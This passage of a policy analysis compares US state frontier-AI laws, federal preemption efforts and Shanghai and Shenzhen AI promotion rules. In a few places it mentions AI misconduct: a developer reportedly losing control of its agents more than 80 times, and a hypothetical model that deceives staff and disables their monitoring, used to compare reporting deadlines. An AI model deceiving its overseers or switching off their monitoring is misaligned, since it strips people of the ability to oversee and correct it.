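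There is some support for the view that each state frontier law makes the next one easier to write. California's SB 53 gave New York a text to copy, and Illinois then added audits. SB 53 also requires annual recommendations on whether its definitions still cover the right models and developers. New York's regulator can add reporting duties and, starting in 2028, must recommend changes to the act in its annual reports. None of these steps has slowed a developer yet.

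States can also use a company's public promises against it in court. Much of California's case against OpenAI rests on the difference between what the company told the public about its safeguards and what the state says the company did. A law that requires every large developer to publish its safety practices gives attorneys general more statements to check, and SB 53 separately prohibits materially false ones. California also protects safety staff who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees may know about near misses that the company has no duty to report.

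But information only helps if officials can use it in time. A company may train and release several models while a legislature debates one bill. The governors of California and New York have also both rejected release bans, so a state that learned of a dangerous model from a quarterly summary would still have to find another law to stop it, persuade the federal government to act, or rely on the company. The case for disclosure therefore depends on states being willing to pass stronger laws later, when the companies will probably be richer and the states more dependent on the taxes they pay.

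California should soon produce better evidence. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. A first summary with no incidents, in a year when OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, would suggest that the definition of an incident was too narrow or that companies weren't reporting. A summary with many incidents would help the law's defenders more, particularly if legislators then used it to justify new duties.

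To find out whether the laws delay releases, researchers could compare the time from the end of training to release before and after each law takes effect. They would also need to compare large frontier developers with those below the revenue threshold. This would be difficult, because there are few such companies and their security practices changed a lot after July 2026. Internal records would be more convincing. Emails or minutes produced in a lawsuit would be good evidence of an effect if they showed managers postponing a release because a safety test required by their framework was unfinished and because lawyers had warned them about SB 53.

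The California case could also show how much a state can slow AI development without passing a new law. If the court orders OpenAI to meet specific safety conditions before it tests its most capable models, the state will have slowed frontier development directly, using unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to every business in California.

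## Whether Washington can remove the state laws

The main federal proposals would leave general business laws like those alone but override much of the state frontier laws. Since the spring of 2025, the White House and Republicans in Congress have tried to override state AI laws by statute, by executive order and in court. By early December 2026 all three frontier laws were still on the books, but Colorado had weakened a different AI law while it was being challenged in court.

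### Attempts in Congress

Congress could override all three frontier laws with a single statute. It first came close in the summer of 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1 on 1 July.

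That vote makes the Senate look more united than it probably is. The proposed freeze came with no federal safety rules, and some senators who rejected it might accept preemption in return for something else. Sen. Marsha Blackburn has since drafted her own AI bill, and her office's list of its contents includes a section on preemption.

The second attempt came that November. President Trump urged House Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation in the defence bill or pass it separately, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a provision attached to it, called a rider, can become law without winning a vote of its own. This rider also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections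 for Three Years* (2026).

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The National Law Review described it as a four-page document of recommendations that imposed no duties and preempted no state law. That month the White House and House Republican leaders planned to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, hoping to attract Democratic votes, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

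Representative Jay Obernolte instead offered federal safety duties in exchange for preemption. He spent months looking for a Democrat to join him before persuading Representative Lori Trahan, according to a commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support a bill. They released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June.

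Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to its preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

The draft's sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had yet reached the House floor.

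Congress has another chance to attach a preemption rider to the defence bill for 2027. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* doesn't list preemption among the House bill's technology provisions, which include a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department.

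By late November, the main technology dispute over the bill was about chip exports to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House leaders of both parties wanted new export restrictions in the final text. Negotiators could still add a preemption rider late, because the two chambers write the final version in private, but the rider would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

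### What the president's order could do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after the defence rider failed. The order could only use powers that federal agencies already held. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws and identify those that a new Justice Department task force should challenge.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the other steps went slowly. By May, about two months after the deadline, the Commerce Department still had not finished its evaluation, according to the National Law Review. A policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had also stalled, as had a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had opposed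 the FCC's efforts.

The order's threat to withhold broadband money was more immediate. The federal programme is worth $42.5 billion, but the threat applied only to "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. A state that lost money could argue that Congress created the programme to pay for internet access and never authorised the Commerce Department to attach conditions about AI.

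The threat didn't stop the states that mattered most for frontier AI. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after Trump signed the order. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 the following spring, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The threat may have deterred poorer or more rural states from passing their own laws, but that would be much harder to detect.

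On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its proposed policy statement. In the statement, the commission cited Colorado's AI Act as the kind of law that is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, but it doesn't bind a state. A company could cite it in court, but a judge would still have to decide whether a real conflict existed. The FTC's theory also fits the frontier laws poorly. The order criticized Colorado's law because it might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently, but the frontier laws don't dictate a model's answers.

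### Colorado changes its law before a ruling

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the administration's main target in court. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, and xAI sued Weiser on 9 April to block it (National Law Review, 2026).

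The company made four constitutional arguments:

- The act violated free speech by forcing xAI to change what its Grok model says and to make disclosures.
- It burdened interstate commerce by reaching any system that affected even one Colorado resident.
- It was too vague for a company to know what it had to do.
- It denied equal protection by exempting AI systems used to increase diversity.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and relied only on equal protection. It argued that the act made companies responsible for statistical differences between groups, which would push them to discriminate to remove those differences. It also objected to the diversity exemption. The court let the department intervene but never ruled on these arguments. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the weaker replacement, which is based on giving people notice.

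Colorado changed its law 35 days after xAI sued and 20 days after the federal government joined. The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to the change. A state that expects a long court fight against a rich company and the Justice Department has good reason to settle for a weaker law, especially when a loss could set a precedent other companies would use.

But Polis had signed the act in 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it, and in 2025 they postponed its effective date. Colorado businesses had also wanted changes. The lawsuits probably made a rewrite more urgent and may have made it weaker, but some rewrite was likely without them. Comparing the final law with drafts from before 9 April would help separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the earlier pressure within Colorado.

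The same pressure might work less well on the frontier laws. Equal protection, the only argument the Justice Department made in Colorado, has little to do with a report about a cyberattack or a pathogen. xAI's objection to disclosure would apply more easily, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks. A developer could claim that the state is forcing it to speak on a disputed subject. The state would answer that it is asking for facts about the company's own practices, as governments often do.

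The commerce argument would be weaker against the frontier laws than it was in Colorado. There, xAI said it might have to retrain its model for the whole country to comply with one state's rules, but the frontier laws don't require developers to retrain their models.

It is less clear whether anyone has sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November account of the year's federal moves against state AI laws mentions lawsuits only over Colorado's act, but that is weak evidence that these three frontier laws have not been challenged in court. The large developers have less reason to sue than xAI had in Colorado, because OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape two of the three laws and compliance costs the large developers little.

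### Pressure on the people who write the laws

Washington has also tried to stop state bills before they become law. In Utah, a state House committee approved Doug Fiefia's bill without a dissenting vote. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to its majority leader on 12 February 2026 to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The White House needed no legal authority to send that letter. The bill had not yet become law, and the Republican leader who received the letter had reasons to stay on good terms with a Republican president. The same letter to Democratic leaders in Albany would probably have helped the bill's supporters.

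Federal pressure seems to have worked only in Utah and Colorado, where the administration had local help. The president's party controls Utah's legislature, and Colorado's governor already doubted his own state's law. New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws. Connecticut also passed a broad AI law in 2026, although the trade group CCIA had asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

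Companies and investors can try to defeat the sponsors of these laws at elections. Leading the Future, a political committee, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Alex Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Few state legislators could match that money, so the threat may discourage those who are considering sponsoring a bill. In September 2026, Bores still joined the sponsors of the other two laws in asking developers to agree on a slower pace.

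After sponsoring his bill, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in Utah's Republican primary on 23 June. The result is weak evidence of how voters view AI, because they may have cared more about other issues. But a legislator elsewhere could reasonably conclude that a Republican can defy the White House on frontier AI and still win a primary.

Opponents of preemption have spent money too. Shortly before Trahan published the June draft, Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, began running ads in Massachusetts urging her not to support a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to challenge state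 laws that Congress had meant to spare.

By November Trahan had changed her position on preemption. The advertising, the letter, criticism from other Democrats and the July attack on Hugging Face may all have contributed.

### Three versions of a federal law

The June draft, the July bill and Trahan's November rewrite would affect the states quite differently, because each describes the laws it displaces in a different way.

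| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's rewrite, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Rules aimed specifically at developing AI models | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Rules less protective than the federal ones |
| End date for the bar | Three years after enactment | None | Full text not released |
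| Federal deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Full text not released |
| Could New York pass a stricter reporting rule? | Probably not for three years | Probably not | Yes |

The June draft covers the widest range of state rules. It would preempt any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. It would spare general laws, common-law lawsuits, and rules on how people use or deploy AI.

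Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the draft doesn't distinguish this from preempting them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said more cautiously that the clause could preempt the three laws. That caution seems right, because the line between developing and deploying a model is hard to draw, and a safety framework covers both. California could argue that its duty to publish a report when a model comes out regulates the release, which the draft leaves to the states.

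The July bill replaces this general description with a list. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. Each area is tied to catastrophic risk, so laws on deepfakes, hiring or chatbots for children would mostly survive.

The bar in the July bill also has no end date, so the states would have to wait for Congress to lift it. Fiefia objected to a three-year bar at the December panel in Washington, but the three-year limit comes from the June draft.

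The bill doesn't define "new". It could mean duties that a state adopts after the federal law passes, which would leave all three frontier laws in place, or any duties beyond those in the federal law, whenever the state adopted them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) supports the broader reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets. The bill also forbids states to "enforce" such duties as well as to adopt them, which makes more sense if Congress had existing laws in mind. A judge would probably accept the sponsors' broad reading, but one who looks mainly at the enacted text might give the summary little weight.

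The list has a gap that would matter a great deal to a state that wanted to slow AI down. It covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, and it seems to cover any rule that requires approval before a developer releases a model. But a law that prohibited the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, like the ban that New York dropped from the RAISE Act, doesn't clearly fall into any of the three areas. On a literal reading, the bill would displace the mild duties that states have imposed but still allow this more severe restriction. A developer would reply that a state ban obstructs the federal system for emergency pauses, and a court might well agree.

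The federal duties that would replace the state ones are stricter in several ways. For example, the bill would require a report whenever a developer loses control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. That would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face attack, whereas OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce pause the development, internal use or release of a dangerous model. A first order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days with renewals. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, ten times California's maximum fine for a violation, and its managers could go to prison.

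Under the July bill, state attorneys general could ask to receive developers' incident reports, and they could sue a developer for up to $1 million a day or for an injunction forcing it to comply. New York's attorney general can't get an injunction under the RAISE Act. The bill would therefore take away much of a state's power to write rules for developers but give its attorney general a stronger way to enforce federal ones.

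It is less clear how independent those lawyers would be. If the US attorney general sued a developer first, no state could sue it over the same violations until that case ended. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would put the state's case on hold. A federal administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a weak lawsuit to delay the states. A new official at the Commerce Department could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide which companies the law covers. The thresholds would still have to cover the developers that pose catastrophic risks.

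Trahan's rewrite, which she summarised on 19 November, would turn section 9(b) into floor preemption. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

### New York's 72-hour rule under each version

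Suppose a developer finds out at noon on 1 March that one of its models, outside any test, has deceived its staff and switched off their monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody's life is at imminent risk. New York's law would require the developer to report this to the state by noon on 4 March.

Under the June draft, the federal deadline would be 16 March. If the draft displaced New York's rule, the company would have twelve more days before it had to tell any government. New York could argue that its rule still applied to a model already on the market, since the draft leaves states in charge of what happens once a company deploys one. If that argument failed, New York's rule would have no effect for three years. It could then take effect again without a new vote, because preemption blocks enforcement of a state law without repealing it.

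Under the July bill, the company would have to report to the Commerce Department by noon on 4 March. The bill copies New York's deadline, including when the countdown begins. New York would probably lose its own reporting rule, but its attorney general could ask for a copy of the federal report.

With this change, New York would lose control over when it saw the report and what the report had to contain. The bill sets no deadline for passing reports on to the states. The attorneys general would opt in under federal regulations, but the bill allows the Commerce Department to write those regulations without requiring it to. A department that disliked state involvement could delay it by not writing them. If New York later decided that 72 hours was too slow, it would have to persuade Congress to change the deadline.

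Under the November rewrite, whether New York's incident-reporting rule survives depends on what Trahan's staff mean by "more protective". If the federal deadline stays at 72 hours, New York's would be no shorter. New York's definition of an incident would also be narrower than the federal one, because it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A court that compared only the reporting rules could find New York's weaker and displace it, but a court that compared the two laws as a whole might keep it, because New York also has its own regulator receiving the reports.

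Either way, New York would be in a better position than under the July bill, because it could pass a 24-hour rule for every serious incident without being overridden by the federal law. California would have to shorten its general deadline of 15 days to meet a federal minimum standard of 72 hours. For someone who wants the states to be able to slow AI down, the power to pass stricter rules later matters more than whether one particular reporting rule survives.

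### What the midterms changed

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill that the old Congress hasn't passed expires when the new one begins in January, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

A Democratic House can refuse to vote on a bill that broadly bars states from setting stricter AI rules. Its committee chairs decide which AI bills get hearings, and they can subpoena AI companies. But Democrats can't easily pass a law of their own, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. With 56 senators, they would need at least four Republicans to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, 259 House Democrats would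 need 31 Republicans, and 56 Senate Democrats would need 11.

Trump could therefore veto Trahan's floor, and the Democrats could block a ceiling, but neither would remove the state laws. A veto would prevent stricter federal duties, while California, New York and Illinois would keep their laws and could still pass new ones. As long as the two parties keep blocking each other, the states don't need Congress to pass anything in the next two years.

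A bargain between Trump and Democrats is the greater danger to the state laws. Some Democrats want a federal safety law badly enough to work with Jay Obernolte. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, said in September, "We need to get Jay's legislation done." He and 106 other Democrats had just asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. If another serious incident made federal rules urgent, Trump could offer to sign them in return for a ceiling on state rules. Democrats would then have to decide whether a federal power to pause models was worth more than the states' freedom to act.

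The president also has bargaining power over budgets and defence bills. A Democratic leadership that refused a separate preemption bill might accept a narrow clause about frontier models as part of a larger deal. The clause would look modest because it would leave state laws on deepfakes and chatbots in place, but it would override the state laws most relevant to how fast AI advances.

Democrats also flipped six governorships in the elections and will hold 30. They took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states may now pass frontier AI laws, and more attorneys general may join investigations like the one into OpenAI.

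But voters weren't clearly asking for that. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, an answer that combines worries about electricity bills with worries about dangerous models. Many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. The White House will probably have less influence over the new governors than it had over Utah's Republican legislators, but the governors will also want AI investment.

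### What would settle whether the check lasts

A court ruling on one of the frontier laws would be more informative than anything that happened in Colorado. The free-speech challenge to publication duties is probably the most dangerous for the states, because Congress couldn't overturn a loss. A ruling that a government may not make developers publish their safety plans would apply to a federal law as well. If a state lost because its law burdened trade between states, Congress could still pass a statute allowing that law.

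If the Commerce Department actually withholds broadband money from California or New York because of a frontier law, and a court allows it, the federal government will be able to penalize states financially for those laws without passing a statute. If the states keep both their money and their laws, later threats to withhold funds will be much less convincing.

Trahan's published summary leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal floor. If judges decide, states will keep a power that the president can't simply take away. If the Commerce Department decides, an administration that wants faster development could declare New York's rules weaker than the federal floor, and New York would have to sue to restore them.

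## What the Shanghai and Shenzhen regulations do

The AI laws that Shanghai and Shenzhen passed in 2022 mostly require the cities' own departments to help AI companies grow, whereas the US state laws that Congress might displace put duties on the companies. Chinese localities pass laws like these, known as promotion regulations, for industries they want to develop.

The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress adopted its regulations on 30 August 2022, and the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress adopted its own about three weeks later. Both laws took effect before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. They cover medical devices, self-driving cars and city administration at length, and neither has a rule specifically for large general-purpose models.

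### Computing power, land, money and customers

Article 13 of Shanghai's law requires city departments to plan public computing facilities and write procedures for allocating them. The departments must make sure small and medium-sized companies can get access easily, and they may grant extra computing power as a reward.

Article 32 covers the land and electricity that a data centre needs. Departments can help a key AI project with land classification, floor space and building height. They also give these projects priority for energy quotas, radio spectrum and grid connection. This may matter more than a grant, because a company that connects to the grid six months early can start using its chips that much sooner.

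Article 33 directs the city to set up an AI development fund and encourages state-owned investors to put money into the industry, especially young companies. Other articles offer discounted loans for the first version of a chip or program, and help skilled staff with residence permits, housing and their children's schooling.

Shanghai also creates demand for AI by requiring government departments and state-owned companies to take the lead in buying from a list of demonstration uses. Article 47 lets a public buyer, with approval, skip open bidding for an innovative product even when the contract is large enough to require it. A start-up can therefore win its first big customer sooner, but rivals lose the chance to offer something better or cheaper.

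Shenzhen's law offers similar help. Articles 47 to 49 provide for funds, industrial land and support for skilled workers, and Article 55 adds public investment funds and credit guarantees for start-ups. Article 21 lets the city fund several teams taking different technical approaches to the same problem, then shift money to the ones that do best.

Article 38 requires Shenzhen's public bodies to lead in using AI, and they have moved quickly. The city offered DeepSeek's open model to every district and department in February 2025, the month after its release, according to a 2025 fact sheet from Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat. By then, Longgang district had assembled ten local models. It has also introduced 40 AI tools for government work, including one that drafts official documents.

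Many of these articles commit the city governments only to "encourage", "support" or "explore" something. A company that didn't get its grid connection would probably struggle to sue Shanghai over Article 32. The articles work more as instructions to officials about whom to favour.

### Lighter supervision

Both cities also promise to regulate AI gently. Article 10 of Shenzhen's law calls for "inclusive and prudent" supervision that encourages innovation. Officials still have to sort new AI products by risk and write rules for them, but they start out preferring to let new businesses grow.

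Article 44 turns that preference into a specific permission. For example, a Shenzhen company may test a warehouse robot for which China has no national or local standard, if the robot is low-risk and meets an advanced international standard. The permission doesn't extend to areas that involve national security, the public interest or people's personal safety. Those exceptions are broad enough for a cautious official to refuse many trials.

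Article 9 of Shanghai's AI regulations encourages any AI innovation that the law doesn't expressly prohibit. It also calls for departments to explore a "negative list" for AI research and applications. Such a list would make clear what is off limits, but would also imply that companies need no special permission for anything else.

Shanghai's plan for a list of minor AI offences that go unpunished applies a common administrative practice to AI, so it probably looks less odd in China than it does to an American reader. Shenzhen's finance bureau published a similar list for accountants and government suppliers in December 2024, in the same issue of the city gazette as the city's latest package of AI subsidies. That list excuses certain small violations that did little or no harm if the offender corrects them promptly.

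### High-risk products

Each law also has one article that could meaningfully slow AI down. Shanghai's Article 65 puts high-risk AI products and services on a list and subjects them to compliance review. Shenzhen's Article 66 requires an assessment before a high-risk application goes into use, along with a warning about its risks. For everything else, both cities ask for disclosure beforehand and check afterwards.

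Neither law defines "high-risk". Both leave the details to separate measures that the city government was supposed to write. Neither city appears to have published them, although local measures are easy to miss. Without those measures, a company can't tell whether its product is high-risk, and officials have no procedure for reviewing it. It is unclear whether either city has ever held back a product under these articles.

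These two articles authorise the city governments to add to companies' obligations by rule, so either mayor could issue a fairly strict review procedure without going back to the people's congress.

Even a strict procedure might not cover the most dangerous stage of frontier development. Shanghai's review covers "products and services", and Shenzhen's covers "applications". A company that trained a model and used it only in its own laboratory could argue that it had no product, service or application to review. Shenzhen could define "application" to include internal use, but the word would still be a poor fit for a model in training.

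### The ethics committees

Shanghai's Article 66 sets up an expert committee to draft ethical guidelines, advise government departments and assess the risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety. The article gives the committee no power to stop a product it considers dangerous.

Shenzhen's committee has a slightly stronger role on paper, because Article 65 directs it to "assess and supervise" whether companies follow ethical and safety norms. But the city's Bureau of Industry and Information Technology does the committee's daily work. That bureau also writes Shenzhen's AI industry plan and pays companies to upgrade with AI. Under Article 61, it is also responsible for publicising the industry's achievements and guiding public opinion. Article 70 lets people report companies to the same bureau for breaking ethical norms.

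A bureau official who delayed a leading company's product would hurt the figures the bureau reports on each year. Supervision is still possible despite this conflict, and the bureau knows the companies well. But the law gives nobody outside the bureau, which also sponsors the industry, a clear duty to insist on supervision.

It is unclear whether Shenzhen ever set up this committee. In November 2024 the city government created a broader system for science and technology ethics through an implementation plan. The plan puts the system under the guidance of the national ethics committee and the provincial authorities. A panel of experts advises it, and its office is in the Science and Technology Innovation Bureau. That bureau also hands out Shenzhen's subsidies for training AI models, so the system has a similar conflict.

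### What companies may not do

Shanghai's Article 67 and Shenzhen's Article 72 both forbid AI products that endanger national security, invade privacy or discriminate against users on grounds such as race, sex or religion. They also ban using algorithms to cheat consumers, for example by charging loyal customers more. Shenzhen also bans products that endanger physical or mental health, which could cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

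These prohibitions apply to companies of every size, and Shenzhen's apply to research as well as products. But they add little to Chinese national law. Someone who breaks Shenzhen's Article 72 faces punishment under the Civil Code or national laws on security, personal information and consumer rights. Shanghai's law contains no penalty for breaking Article 67, so a regulator would need another statute to punish a violation.

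Article 72 also requires organisations that research or use AI to assess how their products might harm public security and other interests. A careful company might learn something from the assessment, but organisations don't have to show the results to anyone.

Both regulations also set duties for particular uses of AI. Shanghai requires companies that identify people by their faces or fingerprints to maintain technical safeguards, and it forbids employers from discriminating when they use AI to recruit or promote staff. Shenzhen requires anyone who supplies AI for public decisions, or for commercial uses that affect the public interest, to explain the algorithm in terms ordinary people can understand.

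### Counting the articles

One way to compare promotion with restraint is to sort the articles by chapter, since the drafters grouped them by purpose.

| Chapters | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions, definitions and dates | 14 | 13 |
| Research, infrastructure, industry and uses of AI | 51 | 50 |
| Governance and security | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 72 | 73 |

By this method, articles that promote AI outnumber those that govern it by about seven to one in Shanghai and five to one in Shenzhen. The method is easy to check but rough, because an article's chapter doesn't always match what the article does. For example, Shenzhen's rule on removing identifying details from personal data is in a promoting chapter, and Shanghai's provision on unpunished offences is in the governing one.

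A stricter count includes only the articles that limit what AI developers or users may do, or that require them to address a risk. Each law has five: Articles 65 and 67 to 70 in Shanghai, and Articles 33, 66, 69, 71 and 72 in Shenzhen. These make up about 7% of each law, and two of the ten depend on risk rules that may not exist.

Neither count measures how much an article matters. Shenzhen's article on hosting academic conferences counts as much as its article on high-risk applications. Nothing suggests that Shenzhen has used Article 66 to require approval for every large model, but if it did, that one article could outweigh all fifty in the promoting chapters.

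### A comparison with SB 53

California's SB 53 is a different kind of law, as four basic questions make clear.

| | California: SB 53 | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties? | Companies that train frontier models, mostly those with over $500 million in revenue | Mostly city departments; everyone for prohibited acts | Mostly city departments; everyone for prohibited acts |
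| What triggers them? | More than 10^26 computing operations, plus revenue for most duties | For review, a place on the city's high-risk list | For review, a high-risk use, which the city must define |
| What must a company report? | Its safety framework, new models, risks from internal use, and critical safety incidents | Disclosure of lower-risk products and services; the city also encourages evaluation reports on models that affect the public interest | Explanations of some algorithms; disclosure of lower-risk applications |
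| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the law itself | None in the law itself; national laws apply |

If a developer lost control of a frontier model and someone died as a result, the developer would have to report the incident to California. Neither Shanghai's nor Shenzhen's law requires companies to report incidents, though China's national rules might.

California's SB 53 doesn't apply to a small company selling a biased hiring tool, while Shanghai's law prohibits both selling the tool and using it to discriminate. The Chinese laws cover far more companies and a wider range of harms. SB 53 covers very few companies, but it specifies what they must report, the deadline, the office that receives the report and the fine, so an official can tell when a company has broken it.

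### A law that Beijing asked for

In an official explanation published with its regulations, Shenzhen's people's congress said the regulations "fully implement the spirit" of President Xi Jinping's instructions on developing AI. It also cited an October 2020 reform plan from the general offices of the Communist Party's central leadership and the State Council. The plan covered 2020 to 2025 and required Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring several new fields, starting with AI and self-driving vehicles.

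The praise for Xi is weak evidence by itself, because Chinese officials credit the leader for most things they do. The 2020 plan is better evidence, because in it the central leadership named AI as a field for Shenzhen to explore, and the city used its special legislative power to carry out the assignment.

Beijing still seems to have left Shenzhen some discretion. The explanation described the approach as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation", and the city had to decide what was reasonable. The city also responded to local complaints. For example, companies and industry bodies wanted proper statistics on the AI industry because regions disagreed about which companies to count, and Article 9 requires the city to collect them.

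The drafters noted that China had no national law for the AI industry and wanted Shenzhen to be the first to try out Chinese methods of governing AI. This resembles Justice Brandeis's idea of a state as a laboratory, except that Beijing chose the subject of Shenzhen's experiment, while Oklahoma decided for itself to experiment with regulating the ice business.

### Computing vouchers and other subsidies

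Since 2022, both cities have done much more to carry out the articles that promote AI than the ones that restrain it. Their main tool is the voucher, with which the city refunds part of what a company spends on computing power, access to models or training data.

In October 2023, Shanghai issued its *Several Measures to Promote the Innovative Development of Large AI Models (2023–2025)* to implement the 2022 law. The five bodies that signed the measures included the party's cyberspace office in Shanghai, the local arm of the internet regulator that approves chatbots.

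In December 2024, the Shanghai government set a target of more than 100 exaflops of AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, as part of its plan for using AI across the city. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Many companies share the machines, so in practice they couldn't all work on a single model. If they did, without a pause, they would reach the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in less than twelve days. In the same plan, the government promised cheaper electricity for computing centres.

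The two cities' largest voucher schemes are fairly similar. Shenzhen's come from the December 2024 package, and Shanghai's from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Several Measures to Further Expand the Application of AI* (2025).

| | Shenzhen, December 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Up to 500 million yuan a year; 50% of a training contract, 60% for start-ups; limit of 10 million yuan | 600 million yuan; 30% of rent, and up to 100% for a year for small, young companies |
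| Access to models | Up to 100 million yuan a year; 30% of the cost; limit of 2 million yuan | 300 million yuan; 50% of the contract; limit of 5 million yuan |
| Training data | Up to 50 million yuan a year; 30% of the contract; limit of 2 million yuan | 100 million yuan; 30% of the contract; limit of 5 million yuan |

Shanghai's computing vouchers alone total about $84 million, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Shenzhen's package has 18 measures, six of which have annual budgets totaling 1.1 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million. The package is valid for two years from 18 December 2024, so it will soon expire unless the city renews it.

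The voucher makes a large difference to a small company. A Shenzhen start-up that signs a training contract for 5 million yuan can get back 3 million, so a start-up with only 2 million yuan to spend could train on two and a half times as much computing power as it could without the voucher.

The limit means that the biggest developers gain much less. A company with a 1 billion yuan training contract would get back at most 10 million yuan from Shenzhen, or 1%. The vouchers therefore probably speed up the many companies that build on existing models much more than the few that might train a frontier model. Leading developers have more to gain from cheap power, land and state investment. Shenzhen's package also includes plans for AI investment funds worth around 10 billion yuan.

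Shanghai continued to offer vouchers in 2026. The commission's notice announced four application rounds for the year, the first in May, but gave no total. In July the city added support for AI in manufacturing. It offers up to 40 million yuan ($5.9 million) to companies that rent computing power for industrial models and AI agents, Yicai Global (2026) reported.

### What the cities ask for in return

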